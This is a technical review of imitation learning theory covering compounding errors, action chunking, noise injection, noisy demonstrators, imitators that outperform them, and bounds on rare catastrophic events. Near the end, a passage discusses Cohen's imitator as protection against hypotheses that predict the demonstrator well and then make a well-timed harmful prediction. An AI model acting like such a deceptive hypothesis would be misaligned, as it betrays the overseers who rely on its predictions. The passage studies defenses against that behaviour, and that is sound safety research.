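In a simpler example, each step multiplies the deviation x by either 1.1 or −1.1 and then adds the imitator's action, and the imitator doesn't know the sign. Any smooth reaction makes the deviation grow for at least one of the signs, but other kinds of policy can cancel it. An imitator that alternates between adding 1.1x and subtracting 1.1x does so within two steps, after at worst multiplying the deviation by 2.2. Choosing between the two at random also works with a probability that rises quickly over time, though the deviation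 grows much larger in an unlucky run. A policy with memory can test one action and work out the sign from the result.

Simchowitz and colleagues show that techniques like these also avoid exponential error growth in their main construction. This may help explain the success of diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so their randomness can vary with the state. In the simulations, diffusion policies did better than the ordinary network even though the demonstrator was deterministic.

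Another approach is to make the imitator's actions vary more smoothly near the recorded path. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost et al., 2026) has the policy look up similar recorded states while it runs and average the actions predicted from them. This improved performance by 15–46% over standard behavior cloning. But smoothness alone can't guarantee worst-case performance, because the lower bound applies to smooth imitators too.

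### Predicting several actions at once

Most robot policies now use action chunking. The policy predicts a sequence of actions from a single observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before observing again. This can help in the examples above, where the imitator's own reactions enlarge the deviation. The imitator doesn't react during a chunk, so a stable system has time to shrink the deviation by itself.

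Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a bound for action chunking in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is open-loop stable and the chunks are long enough, the total squared deviation from the demonstrator's path is at most a constant, independent of H, times the squared action error on the demonstrator's states. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's stability constants. The robot has to execute the chunk, because the lower bound still applies if it predicts many actions but uses only the first. The theorem also assumes that the predicted sequence would be stable in some model of the system, even if that model is wrong.

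Open-loop stability is a realistic assumption for a robot arm whose actions are target positions, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm toward each target. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking failed badly on a simulated running robot without such a controller.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) analyzes a system in which deviations neither shrink nor grow on their own. If the state is off by d, the imitator's action may be off by d plus its copying error, and the next state by about 2d. The deviation can therefore double at every step, growing by a factor of 2^H over H steps. With chunks of k actions, every action in a chunk depends on the same observation, so each adds at most about d. The deviation then grows by a factor of k + 1 per chunk, or (k + 1)^(H/k) in total. For H = 100, the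 growth factor is about 10^30 without chunks and 2,601 with two chunks of 50, if the imitator can predict 50 steps ahead.

The same bound holds for a policy that chooses a new action at every step but looks at an observation from k steps earlier. So in this analysis, chunking reduces compounding because older observations contain less accumulated error, not because the policy makes fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues compared the options on a suite of 90 simulated manipulation tasks and on Tool Hang, a harder task requiring precise insertion.

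| Policy | Success on 90 tasks (Libero-90) | Success on Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from a delayed observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action, with a random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay was enough for the 90 tasks but not for Tool Hang, where a random delay recovered most of the difference. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that predicting each action from several past observations works like averaging several models.

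Some of the gain from chunking is unrelated to compounding errors. People pause while they demonstrate, for example after grasping a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has waited. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tested this by replacing human demonstrators with programs that used no memory beyond what the policy could see. On all four simulated tasks, the best policy then executed one action at a time. Executing four actions at a time worked best only with the smallest dataset tested, 100 demonstrations of a furniture-assembly task, which suggests that compounding errors matter most when data are scarce. Letting policies see more past images also removed the advantage of long chunks. The success rates in the table therefore probably overstate how much compounding error chunking prevents.

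### Adding noise to the demonstrations

The two-world example would be easy if the recordings showed how the demonstrator reacts to x. Noise injection supplies this information by slightly disturbing the demonstrator's actions during recording. The car executes the disturbed action, but the dataset keeps the one the demonstrator intended. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) traces the method to DART, a 2017 algorithm. Pomerleau's shifted road images served a similar purpose.

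Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrator's states are spread out widely and smoothly enough. Zhang and colleagues make weaker assumptions, namely that the demonstrator keeps the system stable, that the system and the policies are smooth, and that the noise in the demonstrations, of size σ, is not too large. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and half clean, the squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times the squared action error on this mixture. The system doesn't have to be stable by itself, so the result covers cases where chunking fails.

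The noise enters through the actions, as copying errors do, so it pushes the system furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest. It therefore doesn't need to reach every possible state. The clean demonstrations are necessary because drives with added noise follow a slightly different path on average, and a policy trained only on the noisy drives can retain an error that no amount of data removes.

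Zhang and colleagues added disturbances of about 0.4 to the simulated running robot's controls, which range from −1 to 1. Training the imitator on the disturbed actions made it perform very badly, but training it on the intended actions improved its performance to about the level of DAgger, even though the imitator never ran during data collection.

People may find it hard to demonstrate delicate work when their controls jerk at random. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) instead adds noise to the recorded states after the demonstration, then generates paths that lead back to the demonstrator's. This requires a simulator.

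### Rounding actions to a finite set

Action quantization replaces each real-valued action with one from a finite set, for example by dividing the range of steering angles into equal bins. The imitator can then match the rounded action exactly, so log loss works again. Robot policies built like language models need this step because they output discrete tokens.

Rounding introduces an error ε_q that more demonstrations can't remove, and this error can also compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* gives conditions that prevent exponential growth. If the system is stable around the demonstrator's path and every candidate policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state, the regret for a random demonstrator is of order

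H√(log|Π| / n) + H²ε_q.

The first term is the usual one for log-loss cloning. With 256 equal bins between −1 and 1, the rounding error is at most 0.004, so for H = 100 the second term is about 39 before constants. To reduce the second term, the paper proposes also learning a simulator. The policy then chooses its actions for simulated states and executes them without using the real ones, as if the entire drive were one chunk. This lowers the second term to Hε_q, or about 0.4, but adds the simulator's error. The paper also proves a lower bound of order Hε_q for a broad class of methods that use only recordings.

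The choice of bins also matters because a learned set of actions can have a small average rounding error on the demonstrations and still round badly in a few places. The paper constructs a stable system where this average is tiny, yet even a perfect copy of the rounded demonstrator has regret proportional to H. Equal bins are safer for deterministic demonstrators because they limit the error everywhere.

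### What remains of "demonstrator plus ε"

The imitator's chance of causing any event is still at most the demonstrator's chance plus the total variation distance between their distributions over episodes. But for deterministic drivers with real-valued actions, that distance is usually 1, so the bound is at least 1 and any imitator would satisfy it.

Randomness in the demonstrator can make a bound based on the distance between action distributions useful again. Suppose the demonstrator's actions include Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the imitator reproduces this noise, but its average action is off by 0.001. The two action distributions are then only about 0.004 apart at each step, so over 100 steps the distance between their episode distributions is at most 0.4. The noise also makes the recordings cover a wider range of states, so they show more of the demonstrator's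 corrections.

Without such randomness, the guarantees for chunking and noise injection limit how far the imitator's path strays from the demonstrator's. The error on held-out demonstrations isn't enough to determine even this distance, because it depends on how the imitator reacts off the recorded path. A short distance is also a weaker guarantee than a small total variation distance. It keeps the imitator's reward close to the demonstrator's if rewards change gradually with the car's position, but on the cliff road a path a few centimeters from the demonstrator's may already be over the edge.

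## When the demonstrator makes mistakes

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any error ruins it, and the demonstrator has an independent 5% chance of erring at each step. The demonstrator then succeeds in 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of its episodes, and so does a perfect imitator. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the imitator has zero regret relative to the demonstrator, so the bounds on regret hold. But it scores about 0.994 below the ideal policy, entirely because it reproduces the demonstrator's errors.

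Real demonstrations have milder versions of this problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that demonstrators may overshoot turns, hesitate or move jerkily, and that even a perfect imitator reproduces these faults instead of the policy the person intended. The imitator's error on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the faults, because predicting them lowers that error. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend also running the learned policy on the full task.

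An imitator can try to match the actual demonstrator, slips included, or the clean demonstrator, meaning the demonstrator as they would act without slips. In the example, the actual demonstrator has a value of 0.006 and the clean demonstrator has a value of 1. Most imitation theorems concern the actual demonstrator. To match the clean demonstrator, the learner must tell slips from intended actions.

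### Slips and habits

Some errors are random. A driver's hand jerks on the wheel, but the driver steers correctly in the same state on another day. If such slips are rare, the correct action is more common in the recordings.

Other errors are systematic. A driver who misjudges distances may brake too late before every bend. The recordings then show only late braking, with nothing to mark it as a mistake, and more recordings from the same driver would not change this.

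In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behavior alone can't settle which actions are mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, for every possible reward function there is a planner that produces exactly that policy. A driver who brakes hard may want a smooth ride and misjudge distances, or may enjoy hard braking and judge distances well.

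Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation of a demonstrator's behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as one in which a driver values each action only because they take it. Another explanation, about as short as the sensible one, is that the driver wants the opposite and consistently chooses badly. Ruling these out requires an assumption about people that we can't learn from their behavior. We make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about who is acting irrationally.

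A learner that only copies the demonstrator can ignore this problem, but one that tries to correct the demonstrator's habits can't.

### Learning from a noisy demonstrator's recordings

Random slips are easier to analyze. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues model a noisy demonstrator who takes the clean demonstrator's action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The slips happen during the demonstration, so each one can change every later state. The learner has to match the clean demonstrator using the noisy one's demonstrations.

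They first assume that the learner knows both η and the noise distribution. The learner can then calculate how probable the recordings would be under each candidate policy with the noise added, and choose the policy that makes them most probable. Foster and colleagues showed that with clean demonstrations, the number of recordings needed does not depend explicitly on the horizon H. When the clean demonstrator is deterministic, noise increases that number by a factor of order (1 − η)^−(H+2).

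| Noise rate η | Factor for H = 10 | Factor for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 190 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 8 billion |

The factor stays small while ηH is below about 1, where many recordings contain no slip. Above that, it grows exponentially with the horizon.

An example adapted from their proof shows why. A road ends in a junction at step 100, and any slip before then puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive. The two candidate policies differ only at the junction, where one turns left and the other turns right. The clean demonstrator always reaches the junction, so a learner that picks the wrong candidate turns the wrong way on every drive. The noisy demonstrator reaches it with probability (1 − η)^99, which is about one drive in 160 at η = 0.05 and one in 3.9 billion at η = 0.2. Recordings that end in the ditch don't show which way to turn, and even a recording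 that does reach the junction may show a slip there.

Sriraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm that learns only from recordings can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. On a road where the car recovers from a slip within a step or two, most recordings would reach the junction, so the learner would need far fewer of them.

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, had already proved a similar result for a particular kind of noise. In their construction, the correct action in every state that matters is more likely than any other by more than 25 percentage points, but the learner still needs on the order of 2^H recordings to get close to the clean policy.

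### Asking a noisy demonstrator

The exponential growth disappears if the learner drives and asks the demonstrator what to do in each state. A slip by the demonstrator is then a wrong answer and doesn't put the car in the ditch. Once the learner can drive the first 99 steps, it reaches the junction every time and can ask there. If a fifth of the answers are noise, split evenly between left and right, then 90% of answers are correct, and a handful of questions is enough to learn the correct turn.

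Sriraman and colleagues prove this in general with an algorithm called NAIL. It keeps a weight on every candidate policy, drives with the weighted mixture, and raises the weights of candidates that better predict the demonstrator's noisy answers. To bring the squared Hellinger distance from the clean demonstrator down to d, it needs on the order of

H² log|Π| / (d²(1 − η)²)

drives, where |Π| is the number of candidates. They also prove that some problems require a number of drives proportional to H, so the dependence on the horizon is within a factor of H of the best possible.

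NAIL's polynomial bound isn't always smaller than the exponential bound for recordings. For H = 100 and d = 0.1, it is about 1.6 million times log|Π| at η = 0.2, compared with about 77 billion for recordings. At η = 0.05, it is 1.1 million, compared with about 1,900 for recordings. These figures leave out constants, and NAIL's bound also covers clean demonstrators who act at random, so it is larger than necessary for deterministic ones.

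The demonstrator has to answer the learner's queries without taking control. Sekhari and colleagues point out that methods like AggreVaTe, in which the demonstrator takes over and completes the trajectory, run into the same exponential lower bound, because the demonstrator's mistakes again affect the trajectory.

Their own interactive algorithm queries the demonstrator only when its prediction of the demonstrator's preferred action is uncertain. Its guarantee requires the demonstrator to clearly favor the correct action, but only in states that the clean policy would visit. This condition suits human drivers, who are usually confident in ordinary traffic but may not be in an emergency they have never faced.

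### What the learner must know about the noise

In practice, the learner doesn't know the noise rate. Suppose a driver answers many questions about the same junction, saying "left" 80% of the time and "right" 20%. The driver may always mean to turn left and slip one time in five, or may never slip and deliberately turn right on a fifth of drives to avoid traffic. Both explanations predict the same answers, so the learner can't distinguish them by asking more questions, yet the clean policies differ and may have very different values.

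Sriraman and colleagues therefore assume that the clean demonstrator is deterministic, the noise rate is at most α, and no single action receives more than a share ρ of the noise. They also require α(1 + ρ) < 1, or equivalently αρ < 1 − α. In every state, the clean action has probability at least 1 − α and any other action has probability at most αρ, so this condition makes the clean action the most common.

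Under these assumptions, a second algorithm always drives with the action that has the most weight behind it, and raises the weight of candidates that agree with the demonstrator's answers. It requires only the limits α and ρ, not the actual noise. Compared with a noiseless demonstrator, the number of drives grows by a factor of order 1/(1 − α(1 + ρ))², regardless of the horizon. With ρ = 0.1, this factor is about 1.1 at α = 0.05 and 1.6 at α = 0.2. The corresponding factors for learning from recordings could be 190 and 8 billion.

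The learner can tolerate more noise when the demonstrator's mistakes are spread over more actions. The condition allows noise rates up to about 90% if mistakes are spread evenly over ten actions, but the rate must stay below 50% if every mistake is the same wrong action. Above 50%, that action is more common than the correct one, and the learner would treat it as the clean policy's action.

### Experiments with noisy teachers

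Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on language models by comparing fine-tuning on a teacher's text with on-policy distillation. In standard on-policy distillation, the student samples each token from its own probabilities. In the version their theory suggests, the student writes greedily, always choosing its most likely token.

The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and write down every running total. The noisy teacher replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total everything it wrote was random. About 0.3% of its solutions had no errors. Fine-tuning learned fastest from a clean teacher, but both it and standard distillation learned nothing from the noisy one. The greedy versions reached perfect accuracy with the noisy teacher.

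Standard distillation failed even though the teacher gave feedback on the student's own text. The noisy teacher also answered at random once the student's text contained an error, and sampling kept introducing such errors. This noise is deliberately harsh. In some follow-up runs with shorter problems or less noise, a small amount of noise helped fine-tuning, possibly because it exposed the student to unusual states.

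The second task was GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student had 270 million. The researchers controlled the noise with temperature, a setting for how randomly a model samples its tokens. At temperature 1 the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, near 0 it almost always outputs the most likely token, and high temperatures make unlikely tokens much more common. The teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems at temperature 1. At temperature 4 it solved none, and its text often degenerated into random characters.

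The student solved 9.09% of problems before training. With the temperature-1 teacher, every distillation method did much better than fine-tuning, and the best reached about 40%. With the temperature-4 teacher, fine-tuning made the student worse and standard distillation also failed, but the greedy versions rose above 9.09%.

So a student improved by learning from a teacher that never got an answer right. But this teacher was the same model that solved most of the problems at temperature 1, and it failed here only because the high temperature added random tokens to its output. The experiment doesn't show that a student can learn math from a teacher that can't do it.

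### Imitators that outplay their demonstrators

A learner can also remove errors after training by taking the demonstrator's most common action in every state instead of copying the demonstrator's probabilities. In the 100-step example, if the errors are random and the learner has identified the most common action at each step of the correct path, it succeeds every time, while the demonstrator succeeds in 0.6% of episodes. Identifying those actions may take a lot of data, since few recordings reach the late steps without an error.

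In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study imitation of a group of demonstrators who make mistakes. They consider one decision at a time, with a randomly chosen member of the group supplying each recorded action. An imitator that copies the pooled data exactly earns the group's average reward, so it can't beat the best member, but one that picks the most common action in each situation can. They prove this for a single demonstrator who errs at random, and for a group whose members each know what to do in some situations and act at random in the rest.

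Zhang and colleagues then trained language models on human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the written moves and results, with no board or rules. Each model trained on games by players rated no higher than a set maximum, on a scale where a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten times as much in games between them. They measured the models' ratings in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

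| Highest-rated player in the training games | Model's rating at temperature near 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | About 1500 |
| 1300 | About 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its players |

The first two models beat every player they had learned from, but only at low temperatures. The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move tends not to be a blunder.

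The third model may have failed because stronger players' errors are more alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. They also stress that the method removes errors and provides no evidence that a model can find ideas its demonstrators never had.

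In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues tested the limits of this effect with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and got the rest wrong independently of the others. A model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it was about as accurate as one expert. The correct answer was usually still the most common one because the wrong answers were spread over many alternatives.

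### Errors that demonstrators share

The most common action is a good choice only if no single error is more common than the correct action. The table below compares an exact copy with an imitator that takes the most common action, in three hypothetical states.

| Demonstrators' actions in the state | Exact copy is right | Most common action is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% right, errors scattered | 95% of the time | Always |
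| 20% right, 40 different errors at 2% each | 20% of the time | Always |
| 40% right, 60% make the same error | 40% of the time | Never |

In the last row, choosing the most common action makes the imitator worse than its average demonstrator. If most drivers brake too late before a certain bend, an imitator that reproduces their full mix of actions sometimes brakes in time, but one that always chooses the most common action never does. Adding more drivers with the same habit only makes the learner more certain of the wrong action.

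Averaging the actions of many demonstrators reduces their independent random errors but not the errors they share. If drivers' steering angles differ from the right one by independent random errors, the average of 100 drivers' angles is typically off by a tenth as much as one driver's. If every driver also steers 2 degrees too far left, the average keeps that 2-degree error. Averaging can also create errors that no demonstrator made. For example, if half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the tree.

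Learners can sometimes avoid a shared error if the people who know better supply more of the data. Abreu and colleagues give the example of lawyers, who comment on questions of law more often than other people do. If the people who write about a question tend to be those who know more about it, even a model that exactly copies the pooled data can outperform every individual. In their experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who wrote mainly about what they knew, the model became almost perfectly accurate.

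Sekhari and colleagues built a similar case for a control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each expert chose the optimal action for some positions of the cart and acted at random elsewhere. With two or more experts, none did well alone, but a suitable combination could match the optimal policy. The learner queried every expert and followed the one that seemed most confident, which would fail if an expert were confident but wrong.

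Combining knowledge can also produce answers that no demonstrator could give. Abreu and colleagues asked the model questions that required two facts known to different experts. For example, one expert might know which country a person was born in, and another might know that country's capital. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies, and over 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate fact. The experts' facts were all correct, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could overcome shared errors.

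### How much better than the demonstrator an imitator can be

Regret bounds limit how much worse an imitator can perform than its demonstrator, but they don't by themselves limit how much better it can perform. A small total variation distance between the two would limit both.

The imitator that always succeeds at the 100-step task is at distance 0.994 from its demonstrator in this sense, because it never errs and the demonstrator errs in 99.4% of episodes. At that distance, the inequality would also allow the imitator to lose nearly everything relative to a good demonstrator, so it no longer gives a useful guarantee. The imitator avoids that loss only because it matches the clean demonstrator exactly, which depends on the assumption that the errors are random. If the most common action is itself a mistake, the imitator makes that mistake every time, and nothing in the recordings shows that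 it is a mistake.

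## What the bounds say about rare and catastrophic events

Suppose the demonstrator on the example road causes a fatal crash in one drive in a million. The imitator errs with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, so it departs from the demonstrator's actions in about 9.5% of drives. By the event inequality, its crash rate can exceed the demonstrator's by up to 9.5 percentage points. The guarantee therefore allows a fatal crash in about 9.5% of drives, which is about 95,000 times the demonstrator's rate.

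The actual rate is probably much lower, because most steering errors are harmless. But on the cliff road it would be 9.5%, even though ε is the same on both roads.

### Additive bounds and rare events

An additive bound adds the same allowance to every event's probability, however rare the event is. If the demonstrator arrives late on 30% of drives, an imitator that arrives late on at most 39.5% may be acceptable. If the demonstrator crashes on one drive in a million, the same allowance makes up nearly the whole bound on the imitator's crash rate. To guarantee at most two crashes per million drives, the total variation distance has to be at most one in a million, which for a 100-step drive means an ε of about 10^−8. With 1,000 states, two actions and one policy shared across steps, the log-loss bound guarantees this with about 1.4 billion demonstrations, compared with 28,000 to guarantee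 a regret of at most 5.

To be 95% confident that the crash rate is below one in a million drives, a developer would need about three million test drives without a crash.

When the demonstrator acts at random, the Hellinger distance D gives a better bound on rare events than total variation does:

√Q(E) ≤ √P(E) + D.

If D is 0.01, total variation can be as high as 0.01, which allows a crash in 1% of drives. The inequality above limits crashes to (0.001 + 0.01)², or about 0.012% of drives, which is still 121 times the demonstrator's rate.

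If an event E has probability P(E) under the demonstrator and Q(E) under the system, a multiplicative bound such as Q(E) ≤ 2P(E) would keep rare events rare. Systems that select only mildly among the demonstrator's own actions can satisfy such a bound. An ordinary imitator in general can't, because it may take an action that the demonstrator never takes, and the bound would require that action to have probability zero.

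The bound on reward has a related problem, because it grows with the reward range R. Suppose an ordinary drive is worth between 0 and 100, and a fatal crash subtracts a million. R is then about a million, and the bound allows a regret of about 95,000, although the demonstrator's own crashes reduce its average reward by only 1 point per drive. An imitator that crashes every eleventh drive would satisfy this bound, as would an excellent one. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, R is infinite and there is no finite bound. Capping the penalty at 100 would make R small again, but the reward would then treat a death like a drive spent outside the lane.

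### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

The guarantees so far also assume that episodes restart. This holds for a driving program that gets a new car after every crash, but not for one with a single car. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an imitator that starts with no demonstrations, acts in one unending episode, and can hand any decision to the demonstrator. The behavior of the environment and the demonstrator may depend on the whole history, not only the current state.

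The imitator works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which is a complete policy that the demonstrator might have, and gives each one a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the hypotheses that predicted the action best gain weight.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
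3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. When the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

Suppose that at a fork, one hypothesis assigns 90% to left and 10% to right, and another assigns 60% to left and 40% to right. The imitator goes left 60% of the time, goes right 10% of the time, and asks 30% of the time. If a third hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator will drive off the edge, the imitator asks more often, but it never drives off the edge, because the other two hypotheses give that action zero probability.

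Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.1 and α is 0.001, that is 99%. They also limit the questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12).

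The imitator must therefore ask questions less often over time, but it need not stop. If θ falls like 1/√t, the sum of its cubes is finite, but the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keeps asking indefinitely.

As long as the true hypothesis is in the kept set, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose an action on its own. Asking the demonstrator adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability of that action, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's. Multiplying these factors over all steps shows that a whole history is at most e^S times as likely as under the demonstrator, where S is the sum of the θ's. If S were 3, no event could be more than about 20 times as likely as under the demonstrator.

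The theorem on questions doesn't keep S that small, because it limits only the sum of cubes, and S can then grow like t^(2/3). The resulting event bound is much weaker. Take a bad event B that has probability P(B) over t steps when the demonstrator acts throughout, and write K for t²s/(27P(B)). The probability that B happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the kept set is at most

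t²s / (log K − 3 log log(1 + K^(1/3)))³.

The bound assumes that an action has the same effects no matter who chose it. It approaches zero as P(B) does, but only about as fast as 1/(log(1/P(B)))³. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, it stays above 1 until P(B) is below about 10^−74,000, so it puts no useful limit on the imitator's chance of causing a crash that the demonstrator causes once in a million drives.

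The guarantee is more useful for things the demonstrator would never do. If P(B) is exactly zero, the imitator can bring about B only if the true hypothesis drops out of the kept set, which has probability at most α/w, or 1% here. The designer can reduce this to one in a million by setting α to 10^−7, but this raises the limit on questions by a factor of 10^12.

Real problems may need far fewer questions. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who passes on restaurant preferences for three fussy clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. With about half a million hypotheses, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions over 32,768 steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of 20 runs. Cohen and colleagues deliberately included the true hypothesis in the list. They describe this assumption as a main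 weakness, along with the difficulty of choosing α without knowing w.

In the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen presented this work as protection against hypotheses that predict the demonstrator well and then make a well-timed harmful prediction. As long as the true hypothesis is in the kept set, such a hypothesis can only make the imitator ask the demonstrator more questions.

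The number of questions could still be very large. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an example in the comments with N hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same disastrous action, and only the true one predicts something else. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the rest, which predict the correct action. Since the hypothesis that differs could be the true one each time, the imitator has to ask about all N decisions. If every hypothesis has the same prior weight w, that is 1/w questions, whereas the errors of ordinary Bayesian prediction grow only like log(1/w). When w is one in a million, 1/w is a million and log(1/w) is about 14. Cohen agreed and added that the paper's own bound is even worse, but he expected real observations to rule out a large share of the wrong hypotheses at once.

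Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer questions when the demonstrator is deterministic and has two possible actions. Suppose the dangerous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most m. The imitator takes an action if the hypotheses in favor of it outweigh those against it by more than m, or if none are against it. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator. Each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight at first and at least one hypothesis later, so the total number of questions is roughly log(1/m) + m/w. Christiano accepted this result but thought that m/w might well be 2^100 or more.

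### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Tracking so many hypotheses is rarely practical in a complex environment. The learner in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead measures how far the current situation is from those in which it has already asked the demonstrator, called a mentor in the paper, for help. It asks again when that distance is too large.

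At each step, an action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, given that none has happened yet. The product of these probabilities over T steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the demonstrator's product minus the learner's. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. If the demonstrator is always safe, regret equals the learner's chance of causing a catastrophe.

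Small risks add up over a long run. A learner that is 99.9% safe at each step gets through 10,000 steps without a failure less than once in 20,000 runs. Most theorems about online learning guarantee only that the average regret per step goes to zero, which can leave a catastrophe almost certain. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as the number of steps T grows.

In general, a learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps cannot reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose a road is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other adds a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and learning which is which in one section reveals nothing about the others. After 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections are still unknown, and the learner has to guess there. Each mistake carries little risk, but over a million steps the learner's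 chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result of Plaut and colleagues needs two assumptions. First, the demonstrator's policy must belong to a known set that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Second, knowledge must carry over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the learner uses an action that the demonstrator chose in another situation, safety changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

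The learner keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that don't match the demonstrator's answers. On most steps, it picks a policy at random according to these weights and takes that policy's action if the demonstrator has already chosen the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise it asks the demonstrator what to do. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the weights up to date. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity test limits how bad each one can be.

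If n numbers describe a situation, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and constants. A longer run can have a lower total risk because a learner that expects to run longer uses a stricter similarity test. The table gives these rates for a million steps.

| Numbers describing a situation | Order of the regret | Share of steps with a question |
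|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

For an input of ten numbers, reducing the regret to the order of 0.01 would take 10^42 steps. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the theorem can help only if a much shorter description captures what matters for safety.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to total reward, in environments where some actions can't be undone and nothing resets. They compare the learner's path with the one the demonstrator would have taken from the same start, so an early mistake that can't be undone counts against the learner even if it does its best afterward. Average regret per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help both go to zero, but slowly. When ten numbers describe each situation,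 halving the average regret takes about four million times as many steps. The method also requires a perfect measure of distance between situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of requests for help.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the demonstrator and lets the learner abstain, so it learns only in situations familiar enough to guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. The resulting bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

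### Errors that matter more than others

An average error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose one state in 10,000 is a junction where a wrong turn is fatal. An imitator that always turns the wrong way there, and is otherwise perfect, has an ε of 0.0001, but it makes a fatal turn in about 1% of 100-step drives. Another imitator that brakes slightly late at 1% of steps, without harming anyone, has an ε of 0.01, which is a hundred times higher. Log loss also doesn't account for the consequences of mistakes.

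Weighting errors by the harm they cause, as AggreVaTe does, would fix this, but someone then has to judge the harm. Cohen and colleagues instead use an event's rarity as a clue to how harmful it would be. They argue that a rise in an event's probability from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. People keep the probability of devastating events well below 1%, so if a demonstrator never does something, there may be a good reason. This approach requires no list of disasters, but the learner has to ask about harmless new actions too, and there is little protection from disasters that the demonstrator sometimes causes.

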